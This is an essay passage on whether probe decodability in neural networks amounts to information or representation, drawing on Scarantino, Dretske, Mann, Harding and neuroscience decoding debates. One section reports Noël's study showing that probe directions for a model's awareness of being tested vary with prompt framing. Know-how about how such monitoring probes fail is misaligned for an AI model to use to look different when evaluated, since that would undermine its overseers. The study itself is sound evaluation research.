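Bayesian mutual information comes closest to the idea that a signal carries information relative to an agent's data. Pimentel and Cotterell describe their measure as limiting "the available background knowledge". But they average over cases as they actually occur, which the agent's data may misrepresent. For the agent who had seen the 0.9 detector only once, when it was wrong, a firing lowers the probability of the property from 0.5 to 0.33, which is −0.58 bits on Scarantino's measure. Averaging his measure with the agent's own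 probabilities gives 0.08 bits, which is how much the detector changes what the agent has reason to believe. Pimentel and Cotterell's average measures how well those changes help the agent, and it is −0.48 bits because the agent will usually expect the wrong thing.

The cognitive scientists Gallistel and King, whom Pimentel and Cotterell quote, called the subjectivity of measures based only on an agent's beliefs "deeply unsettling". Scarantino avoids this subjectivity by assuming that the data determine which probabilities are rational. Pimentel and Cotterell instead let a researcher choose the agent's prior, so two agents with different priors can get different amounts of information from the same examples.

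### Skill and knowledge

Giving a probe some data differs from adding a proposition to the background data. Take the exclusive-or of two random bits, x₁ and x₂. Someone who knows x₁ can work out the exclusive-or by learning x₂, so relative to x₁ the second bit carries 1 bit of information about it. A linear probe that receives both bits still does no better than guessing, because it cannot combine them in the right way.

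Encryption makes this difference much larger. In the RSA example from Xu and colleagues, an eavesdropper has an encrypted message and the public key, which includes the product of two large primes. Anyone who knew the primes could decrypt the message. The product mathematically determines the primes, and standard probability theory gives mathematical truths a probability of 1 whatever the background data. So relative to the eavesdropper's data, the encrypted message makes it certain whether the original was friendly or hostile, and on Scarantino's account it carries all the information that the plain text carries. But for an observer limited to ordinary language-processing models, the usable information is close to zero.

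Taking the private key out of the background data doesn't help, because the private key follows from the public key. Taking out the public key as well would misdescribe the eavesdropper, who knows it. In another cipher, the one-time pad, the key is a random string as long as the message, and without it the encrypted text is equally compatible with every message of that length. The text therefore carries no information about the message's tone for someone without the key, however much computing they do. An eavesdropper learns nothing from either type of message, and usable information is about zero for both. Scarantino's account separates the two cases, because the one-time pad's eavesdropper is missing a fact, the key, while the RSA eavesdropper has the necessary facts but can't work out what they imply.

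The symmetry of Scarantino's measure leads to the same conclusion. By Bayes' rule,

p(s | r) / p(s) = p(r | s) / p(r)

so for any fixed background data, a signal carries as much information about a state as the state carries about the signal. Pimentel and Cotterell proved a matching result, that their measure is symmetric for all distributions exactly when the agent's beliefs obey Bayes' rule. Usable information can be far greater in one direction than in the other, as it is for functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. No single set of background data could reproduce that.

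For a linear probe, though, a limit on skill can be equivalent to a limit on knowledge. Suppose the background data include only how common each activation and each tag is, and the average activation for each tag. Many probability assignments fit these facts, and one school of objective Bayesians recommends the one that leaves the most uncertainty. By a standard result in statistics, that assignment is the best-fitting linear probe. In the exclusive-or case, the average activation is the same whether or not the property is present, so a perfect reasoner who knew only the averages would also be guessing. Usable information for a linear observer therefore equals the average of Scarantino's measure relative to this restricted set of facts.

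His theory permits such hypothetical background data. But this is an artificial description of a probe whose training set contains much more than averages, and it doesn't extend to the RSA eavesdropper, whose data include the public key. So in general, V limits skill rather than knowledge. In practice, more examples can often show which of the two is lacking. An agent that lacks knowledge improves with data, whereas a linear probe would still predict the exclusive-or no better than chance after a million examples.

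Scarantino could reply that the encrypted message carries the information, and that usable information measures how much of it a certain type of observer could extract. He holds that a signal's support for a state gives recipients an opportunity to learn, though in practice a recipient "may fail to learn anything". This reply is coherent, but he also wants natural information to explain animal behavior. Information that no animal could extract doesn't explain any animal's behavior, so his theory also needs something like V.

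### Information for a user

Theories that define information relative to a user are more likely to account for the user's skill. In her later work, Millikan treats natural signs as affordances. Something is a sign only relative to an animal that would use it, as with food or shelter. Scarantino takes up the idea and compares an informative signal to a tree that is climbable for a squirrel. But his definition relativizes information only to the propositions available to the user, while a squirrel's ability to climb a tree also depends on its claws.

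*Consequences of a Functional Account of Information* (Mann, 2018) explicitly accounts for skill by treating an agent's background data as dispositions. These data are the propositions that must be true for the agent's behavior to succeed, and a stimulus can carry information for the agent only if the agent is already disposed to respond to it. A rat that has learned to expect food at the sound of a bell has, in this sense, the datum that food almost always follows the bell. An eavesdropper who can't respond differently to encrypted threats and encrypted greetings gets no information from either. Skill is a precondition for information in this account, but once the agent has the disposition, the amount of information depends on the probabilities in its background data, whereas in usable information the observer's limits affect the amount directly.

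Mann's user also has a function, which V doesn't include. He discusses Iglesias's model of the slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose cells gather when food is scarce by moving along a chemical gradient. The model penalizes a cell according to the angle between its path and the right direction, and the amount of information the cell needs depends on that penalty. Cross-entropy penalizes every observer according to the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, whatever the observer is trying to do. A penalty that reflected the user's goals would be more informative but harder to find. Mann notes that biologists would have to infer both the penalty and the cell's bias from the slime mold's behavior.

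Shea gives the user a role only in representation, where the correlations that count are the ones a system exploits. A predictive family contains rules that an observer could use, including many that the network never learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws a related contrast between the "total decodable information" in an activation and the information that later computations use. The total has no definite size until someone specifies the decoder.

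Mann's distinction between natural and intentional signs also applies to probes. A signal between two parties that were shaped to cooperate is an intentional sign for them but a natural sign for an eavesdropper. A probe is like the eavesdropper, because the researcher trains it after the network is finished. The network's own layers adjusted to one another during training, so the same activation may be an intentional sign for the later layers. In *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, Mann accepts that correlational measures cannot distinguish representations from natural signs, but denies that communication theory as a whole must therefore fail to do so. The measures used in probing are all correlational, so his optimism about the wider theory doesn't extend to them.

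### Description length and learnability

Description length is the hardest measure to place, because some of its bits pay for learning. For a Bayesian learner, however, it yields an amount of information in Scarantino's sense. The online code gives each tag a probability that depends on its activation and on all the earlier examples. If the learner updates after every tag, the product of these probabilities is the probability of the entire list:

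L_online = −log₂ p(t₁, …, tₙ | r₁, …, rₙ)

Without the activations, the same learner would need −log₂ p(t₁, …, tₙ) bits. The saving is

log₂ [ p(t₁, …, tₙ | r₁, …, rₙ) / p(t₁, …, tₙ) ]

which is the singular mutual information between all the activations and the whole list of tags, for someone who has seen no labeled examples. Voita and Titov's variational code gives an upper bound on the same code length when it uses the same prior and type of probe.

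The earlier 16-word text, with eight nouns and eight verbs, shows how the result depends on the learner. A learner without activations that starts with a uniform prior over the share of nouns needs 17.74 bits to encode the tags. If the two earlier learners update after every word, the sign learner, which uses the sign of a number in the activation, needs 4.09 bits, and the lookup learner, which treats each word separately, needs 9.29. The activations therefore carry 13.65 bits about the list of tags for the sign learner and 8.45 for the lookup learner. After enough examples, an activation carries almost exactly 1 bit about its own word's tag for either learner, so the 5.20-bit difference comes from learning how activations and tags correspond.

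Description length measures learnability, which is a form of information for an observer who starts with almost no data. It is a poor measure of the information a single activation carries for an observer who already knows the connection. The learner's prior can also be chosen freely, which Scarantino's theory does not allow.

| Probing measure | Closest philosophical counterpart | Main mismatch |
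|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Average of Scarantino's measure | Uses frequencies, which his background data would have to state |
| Probe output and base rates | Skyrms's vector | Includes the probe's errors |
| Conditional probing | Scarantino's measure after a change of background data | A limited probe may fail to combine the data |
| Bayesian mutual information | Scarantino's measure relative to an agent's examples | Averages over actual cases; allows any prior |
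| Usable information | Information relative to a user, as in Mann | The user is hypothetical and has no function |
| Description length | Scarantino's measure for a whole list of labels | Depends on the learner's prior |

### Law and truth

None of these measures depends on why an activation and a property are statistically related. Dretske required the relation to follow from a law, and Shea required it to hold for a common natural reason, while Scarantino also accepts accidental correlations. Even the loosest of the three conceptions of representation that Baker and colleagues describe excludes spurious dependence. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* treats natural information as lawful covariation and mutual information as mere statistical dependence.

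In a neural network, the connection between a text and its activation is never accidental, because the network computes the activation from the text. The correlation between the property and the text can be accidental, as in the dataset whose true statements all came from an encyclopedia. Neither training a probe nor testing it on held-out examples will show that such a correlation is accidental. Stegmann makes the same point about animals, whose learning and evolution respond to a correlation whether or not anything sustains it. But what sustains the correlation matters to whether an animal is justified in expecting it to continue.

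Stegmann also distinguishes how strong a correlation is from how widely it holds. Footprints in one forest might raise the probability of quails by 94 percent, but by only 54 percent if the forest also had pheasants with similar feet. A probe's score measures the strength of a correlation only in the dataset the researcher sampled.

A probe's score is also the same whether or not a theory requires information to be true in each case. Suppose that ten words have activations so similar that no classifier could separate them, and nine of the words are nouns. A probe gives each word a 0.9 probability of being a noun. On Scarantino's theory, all ten activations carry information about the word's being a noun. On Millikan's 2013 account, only nine are signs of a noun, and on Dretske's, none carries the information that its word is a noun. The probe's cross-entropy is 0.47 bits per word whichever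 theory is right.

### The experimenter's population

In probing, the experimenter's dataset sets the reference distribution, which affects the score. Mann proposes that the relevant cases are the stimuli an agent met during the learning period that shaped its present behavior. In probing, these are the probe's training pairs if the user of the information is the probe, or the texts that trained the network if the user is the rest of the network. Researchers usually measure over a dataset like the probe's training pairs, often with equal numbers of each label, and then draw conclusions about the network. The choice of cases can change the score substantially, as it did for the 0.9 detector once the property became rare.

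Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a case where a measurement depends on the experimenter's choices. Some researchers try to determine from activations whether a language model represents that it is being tested. They record activations for prompts that announce an evaluation and for prompts that resemble ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction in activation space, which they score by how well it separates new examples of testing and ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings for each type of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text inside every framing.

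Noël scored all 36 directions on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Depending on the pair of framings, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends with model size, and both results fall within this range. A correlation over four models is normally weak evidence, but the trend for each pair was similar when Noël calculated it from separate halves of the test examples, so the choice of framings does affect the trend. The model accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the scores.

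The directions also changed with the framing. Two directions from the same framings but different task items had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means they are parallel. With different framings, the cosine was about 0.37, or an angle of 68 degrees.

The experiment varied only the prompts that produced the direction and kept the test examples the same, so it is not a pure case of changing the reference distribution. The scores also measure how well a direction ranks examples, not bits. But the experiment does show that "information that the model is being tested" is not well defined until someone specifies which prompts count as tests and what they contrast with. Noël recommends sampling many framings. On a charitable estimate, comparing models reliably takes about nine pairs, and adding test examples can't make up for using only one pair. Noël designed the 36 pairs, and the 0.8 percent figure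 comes from one family of models. In two other families, the trend again took both signs and the model's share of the variance was small, though the figures differed.

### One activation, many properties

An activation that is informative about one property is also informative about whatever correlates with that property. Suppose half the statements in a dataset are true, and one number in the activation is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Half the statements come from an encyclopedia, and the labels "true" and "encyclopedic" agree for 90 percent of statements. The amounts below are in bits.

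| Information in the activation | Labels agree for 90 percent | Labels always agree |
|---|---|---|
| About truth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| About source | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| About truth, given source | 0.47 | 0 |
| About source, given truth | 0 | 0 |

A researcher interested only in the source would find a probe that was right 90 percent of the time. Conditioning on each label in turn would show that the activation follows truth, but only if the researcher had also labeled the statements for truth. If the two labels always agree, no score on this dataset can show which one the activation follows.

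Noël's test examples come close to that. A classifier given only the words of each prompt, and no activations, separated the two types with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The testing examples were multiple-choice questions, with words such as "choice" and "would", and the others were real requests, with words such as "write" and "message". A direction that picked up the multiple-choice format could therefore score well without any information specific to evaluation. As a control, Noël randomly reversed the contrasts that made up the directions in one of the earlier studies. The resulting directions had no systematic connection with evaluation, but their scores were 70 to 116 percent of the published scores.

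On graded theories, a single state normally carries information about many things. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. The cells' activity carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and an element of visual texture. If carrying information is enough for representation, the cells represent all three.

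One way to choose among correlated properties is to pick the one with the most mutual information. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, argues that parts of neuroscience implicitly follow such a rule. In the first column of the table, the rule selects truth. But without a restriction on the candidates, it favors more detailed properties. If each word in a corpus always has the same tag, the data processing inequality implies that an activation can't carry more information about the tag than about the word. The rule would then never select "noun" over "the word *dog*", however the network used the activation. Heemskerk therefore first uses the system's functions to narrow the candidates to those that could explain what the system can do, a restriction that the measure of information can't provide.

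### Does a measurement need a theory?

Probing researchers could reply that a measurement doesn't have to implement a philosophical theory to be useful. Baker and colleagues give this reply some support, saying that a loose notion of representation lets computer scientists study the mathematical properties of activations without first settling whether the activations are representations in a stricter sense. They add that stricter notions aren't necessarily more correct, since different notions serve different research projects. An engineer choosing a layer for a classifier can compare cross-entropies without considering Dretske's theory, and researchers can use pointwise V-information to find mislabeled sentences whatever natural information turns out to be.

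How well the reply works depends on how the researcher uses the score. Stegmann distinguishes what animals use from what scientists mean by "information", and a similar distinction applies here. A score that helps an engineer build a classifier may still fail to measure what researchers mean when they write that a network "encodes" a property. Barez and colleagues note that low accuracy may reflect the probe and not the activations. That difference hardly matters to an engineer committed to the probe, but it matters a great deal for a claim about the network. Similarly, the studies that Noël examined used their scores to make claims about how awareness of testing changes with model size, and a score that mostly reflects the prompt isn't useful for that purpose.

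*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends that researchers draw on philosophical theories of content to improve their methods, and gives Harding's criteria for representation as an example. It adds that general talk of "features" can obscure whether a state is about an object, a property or a relation. This is good advice for researchers who want to say what a state is about. Researchers who use probes for other purposes often need much less theory, but they still have to answer some of the questions on which the theories differ.

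Suppose a company wants a linear probe to flag false statements by a chatbot. It needs to know how the probe performs on the statements the chatbot will actually make, with false ones as common as they are in practice. It also needs some reason to expect the correlation the probe relies on to last, which a high score on held-out data doesn't provide. It doesn't need a theory of content, and information that a linear probe can't extract is irrelevant to it.

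## Whether decodability shows representational content

A researcher who claims that a model represents truth, or that it mistook a noun for a verb, has to say what the model's activations are about, whereas a company that only wants to flag false statements does not. Researchers often support such claims in two steps. They first infer that the activations carry information about a property because a probe predicts it on held-out data. They then infer that the activations represent the property because they carry information about it.

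The first step holds if information requires only a change in probability, because a good score on held-out data shows that the activations and the property are statistically dependent. It shows this only for the population the data came from. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes had learned to identify true statements but did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The activations carried information about truth among the original statements, but probably through something that the true ones happened to share.

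According to Millière and Buckner, naturalistic theories of content have converged on two conditions for a state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must use that information to guide its later processing. A theory must also explain how the state can misrepresent the feature.

A network can easily hold information that it doesn't use. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes a version of BERT that judges whether sentences are grammatical, using a linear classifier that reads only the final-layer activation of the first token. A probe might recover each word's part of speech from that word's own final-layer activation, but replacing all of the words' final-layer activations with zeros wouldn't change any of the judgments.

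### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have long made the same inference about brains. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum. It holds that if a researcher can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is "strong evidence about what information those patterns represent". They think the dictum is false, but they first reconstruct the reasoning behind it.

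Few people dispute the first two premises of the argument, that successful decoding shows that information is latent in the neural activity, and that if the brain stores information in a code, there must be some way to decode it. The next premise is a theory of content close to Dretske's later work, on which a state represents what it carries information about, provided that the information is in a format the system can use. The last premise is that a linear classifier resembles the brain's own way of reading its signals. A single neuron can add up weighted inputs, so one downstream neuron could extract whatever a linear classifier extracts, and the classifier can therefore stand in for the brain.

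Ritchie and colleagues reject this last premise. Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could not exploit. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", because they use any weighted combination of inputs that separates the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

Their evidence comes from visual areas whose function researchers know from other methods. Most of the studies use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In the primary visual cortex, V1, neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns, and a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve them. Classifiers can still decode the orientation of a striped pattern from V1, and researchers disagree about why. The voxels may sample the columns unevenly,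 V1's map of the visual field may be biased, or the classifier may pick up responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even where the brain represents the decoded property, the classifier may be using something else.

Motion is a clearer case. Most cells in area V5 (also called MT) respond selectively to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 do. Yet one fMRI study decoded motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and only 65 percent from V5, so a higher decoding score does not always indicate a better representation. Decoding can also miss information that a region represents. Recordings from single cells in macaques show that certain face-sensitive regions strongly represent the identity of a face, but a classifier using fMRI data could not recover it.

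One remedy is to check whether the decoded information predicts behavior. In one experiment, people had to discriminate shapes while researchers decoded the shape's category from their brain activity. Decoding from the lateral occipital cortex succeeded only on trials where the person answered correctly, whereas decoding from early visual areas did not differ between correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that only the lateral occipital information affected the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider this test useful but insufficient, because a region's activity can correlate with behavior merely by correlating with information that other regions use, even if its own information is in a format that no other part of the brain uses.

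Ritchie and colleagues propose testing the format of a region's activity against behavior. Psychologists model people's judgments of similarity as distances in an abstract space, and use those distances to predict choices and reaction times. If the distances between activity patterns in a region predict the same behavior, then the region's format matches one that the person seems to be using. In two studies, people categorized objects faster when the brain's response lay farther from a classifier's decision boundary, as a standard model of decision-making predicts. Ritchie and colleagues say that such results suggest a way forward but don't settle what a region represents. The test is also better evidence of a representation's format than of its location, because a region that merely received a faithful copy of the activity behind a decision would have the same distances and predict the same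 reaction times.

### Who receives the signal

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the problem to a neglected part of Shannon's theory, the receiver. Most brain imaging, they say, treats the experimenter as the receiver and asks what someone outside can learn from the recorded activity. Neuroscience should treat the cortex as the receiver and ask what the rest of the brain can do with it.

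They illustrate the difference with a thermostat whose temperature gauge sends current along a wire to a heater. In one design, the heater runs while current flows. In another, each pulse turns the heater on if it is off and off if it is on. In a third, only the precise timing of the pulses matters, and a steady current has no effect. An engineer who measured only the wire could not tell these designs apart.

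De-Wit and colleagues conclude that a signal is information only if a receiver uses it. If the firing of a V1 neuron never affects V2 or any other area that V1 sends signals to, that firing is not information on their view, even if it correlates with behavior. Most theories of natural information don't require this, but the disagreement is largely about the word "information". The current could be related to the temperature in the same way in all three thermostats while the heater responds differently. Someone who calls that relation information can still agree that a signal the experimenter can decode isn't necessarily one the system uses.

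This point also applies to neural networks. When a researcher uses a probe, the researcher is the receiver, and the probe can combine an activation's numbers in a way that no later layer does. Other parts of the case against the dictum apply less well to neural networks.

Much of the trouble with interpreting decoding results from visual cortex comes from fMRI's coarse measurement. A voxel in V1 contains about 40,000 neurons, and no neuron receives the voxel's average as input. In an artificial network, the activations a probe reads are the same numbers that later layers receive. Coarse measurement therefore shouldn't produce anything quite like the reversal between V1 and V5 in a network, unless the researcher averages activations over tokens or time, as Choi and colleagues did with their speech model.

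The premise about linear reading is also more plausible for networks, because the components of a transformer begin by applying linear maps to an activation. But their weights are fixed, while a probe's weights are fitted to the researcher's labels. An attention head in LLaMA-3-8B reads activations through three linear maps that each produce 128 numbers. Apart from an overall rescaling, at most 384 of the 4,096 independent directions in an activation can therefore affect that head. A probe may easily decode information along the other directions even though it has no effect on this head, but another head may read that information.

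The largest difference between studying networks and studying brains is that a researcher can record every activation and weight in a network, change any of them, and run the same input again. Neuroscientists can stimulate or silence groups of neurons, but far less precisely. Full access to a network still isn't enough to show what it represents. Harding points out that researchers already know exactly what arithmetic a network performs on its activations, but learn very little from this about how it handles information about nouns and verbs. They still need a way to connect the arithmetic to that information.

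### One misclassified word

Harding proposes testing three criteria that many philosophers accept in some form. An activation pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if an individual activation could misrepresent the property. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a definition.

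A successful probe is enough for the first criterion. Testing the other two requires changing the activation so that the later layers decode something different about one property. This is difficult because nobody can directly observe how those layers decode the property. Harding therefore uses successful probes as proxies for the later layers, choosing kinds of probe that those layers could plausibly resemble, such as small linear ones.

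Let h be an activation, a(h) the altered activation, and g a proxy that gives probabilities for the property's labels. An intervention that ablates the property must make every proxy less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

H is the entropy of the proxy's own probabilities, so it measures how undecided the proxy is and not whether it is right. The intervention must also leave other properties alone. For every other property Y, each proxy g_Y should give nearly the same probabilities as before:

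KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

If removing information from a network makes its output worse in the way one would expect, the network was using that information. Suppose a model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If ablating the information about the subject's number changes these to 50 percent each, the model was using number to choose the verb. If the model instead gives "was" a probability of 99 percent, a loss of information about number would not explain the change.

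The test for misrepresentation corrects the property instead. With p as the true distribution over labels, a correcting intervention must move every proxy closer to the truth, again without disturbing other properties:

KL(p ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(p ‖ g(h))

If the output improves in the expected way, the original activation misrepresented the property.

Harding's example is the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose that the version of BERT described earlier classifies it as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the network has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose also that all the proxies give the following probabilities for the activation of "waltzes" at some middle layer.

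| Activation | Noun | Verb | Other | Entropy | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.88 bits | 2.74 bits |
| Ablated | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.23 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Corrected | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 bits | 0.15 bits |

The researcher should first test whether BERT uses part-of-speech information in sentences that it classifies correctly. If ablating this information for a noun lowers the probability BERT assigns to those sentences being grammatical, BERT uses it. The researcher then corrects the activation for "waltzes". If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, this supports the suspicion that it had misrepresented the word.

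The order matters because the ablated activation in the table also meets the definition of a corrected one. The original proxies were confidently wrong, so making them uncertain moved them closer to the truth. If BERT accepted the sentence after that change, the researcher could not tell whether the model now treated "waltzes" as a noun or had only lost a misleading signal. A convincing correction therefore has to make the proxies confident of the right answer.

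The effect of changing an activation also depends on the layer. In the final layer, changing the activation of "waltzes" cannot affect the judgment, because the classifier reads only the first token. In a very early layer, the effect may be hard to interpret because so much computation follows the change. Later components may compensate for it, or the altered activation may be so unlike normal ones that the network behaves strangely.

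It would be easier to copy in an activation from a similar sentence, such as "John danced tangos across the room". Harding objects that this assumes BERT represents "tangos" correctly in that sentence, which is the kind of thing the test is meant to determine. If BERT also represented "tangos" as a verb there, the swap would not correct the error.

No experiment can fully meet the definitions, because they refer to all plausible proxies and all other properties, and a researcher can train only some probes for some properties. A word's part of speech is also closely tied to its role in the sentence, here as the object of "danced". If no intervention can change one without the other, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of them the activation represents. The evidence for a representation is therefore stronger the closer an experiment comes to meeting the definitions.

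### Four questions about a neural response

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues instead distinguish four kinds of evidence that they think neuroscientists already rely on when saying that a neural response represents something. They give formulas for three. Let s be the feature of interest, r the response and n any other features.

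Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature s that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's own variability that s accounts for. Invariance is 1 if the other features have no further effect on the response once s is fixed, and 0 if they account for all of the remaining variability. The fourth dimension, functionality, is whether the brain uses the response as a source of information about s.

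A decoding probe estimates sensitivity. Its cross-entropy gives a lower bound:

Sensitivity ≥ [H(s) − cross-entropy] / H(s)

For the English part-of-speech tags that Pimentel and colleagues predicted from BERT, the bound is 3.38 / 3.61, or about 0.94. Because both ratios have the same numerator, this score also shows that specificity is above zero, but it doesn't show how far above.

A probe's score doesn't determine invariance either. Suppose a language model has a unit that is either on or off, and its state matches the number of a sentence's subject, singular or plural, 90 percent of the time. If both numbers are equally common, the unit's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.53. Suppose also that the noun nearest the verb matches the subject's number 90 percent of the time. The unit might copy the nearest noun's number, in which case it gets "the keys to the cabinet" wrong and its invariance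 to the nearest noun is 0. Or its errors might be unrelated to the nearest noun, in which case its invariance is 1. A probe for the subject's number would get the same score in both cases.

Failures of invariance have caused a long dispute about how the brain represents number. Neurons in the parietal cortex respond to how many items an animal or person sees, and damage to the area impairs judgments of number. But in one study, the number that a region responded to most strongly changed with the size of the items. The neurons may therefore represent some mixture of number and size, at least when the task doesn't require number.

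These measures are less informative when applied to a whole activation in a language model. If 1,024 equally common sentences, half of them with plural subjects, each produce a unique activation, the activation has 10 bits of entropy, 1 of which concerns the subject's number. Sensitivity is 1, specificity is 0.1, and invariance to the rest of the sentence is 0. Like mutual information, these figures would be the same at every layer that keeps the sentences distinct. A researcher has to choose a narrower part of the activation, such as a single unit or direction, to learn anything from specificity or invariance. Pohl and colleagues allow for this by applying their framework to particular aspects of a neural response.

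Researchers use decoders for two purposes, which helps explain why they disagree about how powerful a probe should be. If the purpose is only to measure a statistical relation, the decoder should be as flexible as the data allow. A decoder meant to model how the brain reads the response should be restricted, often to a linear rule. That restriction is a guess about how the brain uses the response, and the decoder's accuracy doesn't test the guess.

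Functionality is a causal matter, which Pohl and colleagues illustrate with a person deciding whether to eat an apple. One brain area might represent the apple's ripeness and guide the choice, while its activity spreads to a second area that plays no part in the decision. Recordings from the second area would predict both the ripeness and the choice. Only an intervention could reliably show which area guides the choice. In monkeys, stimulating neurons in area MT that respond most to a given direction of motion biased the animals toward reporting that direction, which is good evidence that the brain uses those neurons' activity.

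### Predicting activations from properties

Specificity calls for a model that runs in the opposite direction, from properties to activations. Neuroscientists call this an encoding model, and Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, have adapted it to language and speech models. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that reconstructs an activation from a list of known properties of the input. Its error is the unexplained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the regression fails to predict. They then leave out one set of properties and refit:

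contribution = unexplained variance without the set − unexplained variance with all sets

Because the regression also includes the other properties, the contribution is only the variance they cannot explain. This is close to Pohl and colleagues' conditional version of specificity, I(s; r | n) / H(r | n), but uses variance instead of entropy.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on wav2vec2, a model that learns from recorded speech. An ordinary decoding probe identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer. These figures don't show that the speaker matters more in the model, since the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of labels. The encoding probe gave the opposite ranking, as leaving out the phonetic properties increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker's identity did.

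The two kinds of probe differed most on a version of wav2vec2 that Shen and colleagues had trained further to identify speakers. A decoding probe could still recover speech sounds from its top layers at well above the baseline, but speech sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variance in those layers' activations. Removing the phonetic properties from the encoding probe made almost no difference, while removing the speaker's identity left nearly all the variance unexplained.

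For BERT, they asked whether syntactic properties are decodable only because activations identify words. Word meanings and forms, represented with fastText vectors, contributed more than syntax. But leaving out syntax also increased the unexplained variance, so they rejected the idea that words explain everything. However, their syntactic properties included word position and sentence length as well as parts of speech and grammatical relations. BERT receives each token's position as input, so some of syntax's contribution may have come from position rather than grammar.

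An encoding probe measures how much of the variation in the activations a property explains, which brings it closer to a claim about representation than a decoding score does. But it doesn't show whether later layers use the property. Suppose an activation has two numbers, with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers read only the second. The property behind the first number would account for 99 percent of the variance but have no effect on the output. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational and advise caution in reading rankings of properties, because a richer description of a property can explain more variance.

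### What training selects

The best argument for treating probe results as evidence of content is based on how training shapes a network's activations. Training adjusts weights to reduce prediction errors. Voita and Titov found that part of speech is easier to extract from a trained ELMo network than from one with random weights, so training has made it more accessible. Later layers can use linearly accessible information with little computation, and much of it helps with the task. A model predicting the next word after "the keys to the cabinet" will make fewer mistakes if some state tracks the grammatical number of "keys". Millière and Buckner accordingly think that next-token prediction puts strong pressure on a model to track the syntactic roles of words.

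This is a good reason to expect that decodable information is often in use when the property clearly helps with prediction, but it is weaker as a general rule. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned most of its random control tags, yet nobody would conclude that ELMo represents "dog" as a preposition. Information can also remain after further training has made it unhelpful, which may be why speech sounds were still decodable in the network that Shen and colleagues had trained to identify speakers.

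Under the decoder's dictum, decoding a property is strong evidence, but not proof, that a network represents it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often probes succeed on properties the network does not represent. Suppose a network represents half of the properties a researcher tests, and probes succeed on 95 percent of that half. If they also succeed on 70 percent of the other half, a success raises the probability that the network represents the property from 50 to only 58 percent. If they succeed on 10 percent of the other half, the probability rises to 90 percent. Control tasks and random networks can help rule out some misleading successes, but nobody knows the actual rates.

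Even when a network uses the information an activation carries, we still need to explain what would make the activation wrong. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually trigger a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes trigger it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies or bees and is never mistaken. They conclude that a probe and an intervention can together show that an activation carries information and affects behavior, but not what would make it correct or incorrect. To explain that, they appeal to what the state has the function of indicating, which depends on why evolution or training selected it.

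In Harding's tests, the researcher chooses the task and the true labels, and the activation counts as wrong relative to those. Suppose instead that the activation of "waltzes" tracks whether a word is *usually* a verb, and that "waltzes" usually is one. The activation would then be correct, and the later layers would have gone wrong by relying on it in an unusual sentence. Changing the activation would still make BERT accept the sentence, so the intervention can't show whether the error is in the activation or in how the later layers use it.

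A history of selection might settle what an activation represents. Tracking a word's usual part of speech helps BERT predict missing words only because that is normally the word's part of speech in the sentence. The actual part of speech therefore explains the success more directly, just as, in Shea's theory, food explains a frog's feeding better than small black things do. On that reasoning, the activation represents the word's part of speech in this sentence, and it is mistaken when that differs from the usual one.

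Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a state has content only if it carries information about something and evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information helped the system. Probing a finished network gives evidence about the first requirement but not the second. Probing a network at many points during training, as Wang and colleagues did, shows when a property became decodable, but it doesn't show that training preserved the relevant weights because they made the property decodable.

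Some readers of Coelho Mollo and Millière's account object that it is too permissive. One points out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behavior. Another holds that no causal history is enough for meaning, because a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. The account does seem to allow content in very simple devices, but Coelho Mollo and Millière separate content from understanding, and say that a system can have states with content without having a mind. Whether the account is too permissive depends on what a theory of content has to explain. A theory that attributes content to a simple controller could still do what they want, which is to distinguish content from mere correlation, make sense of error, identify the states that carry content, and help predict the effects of interventions.

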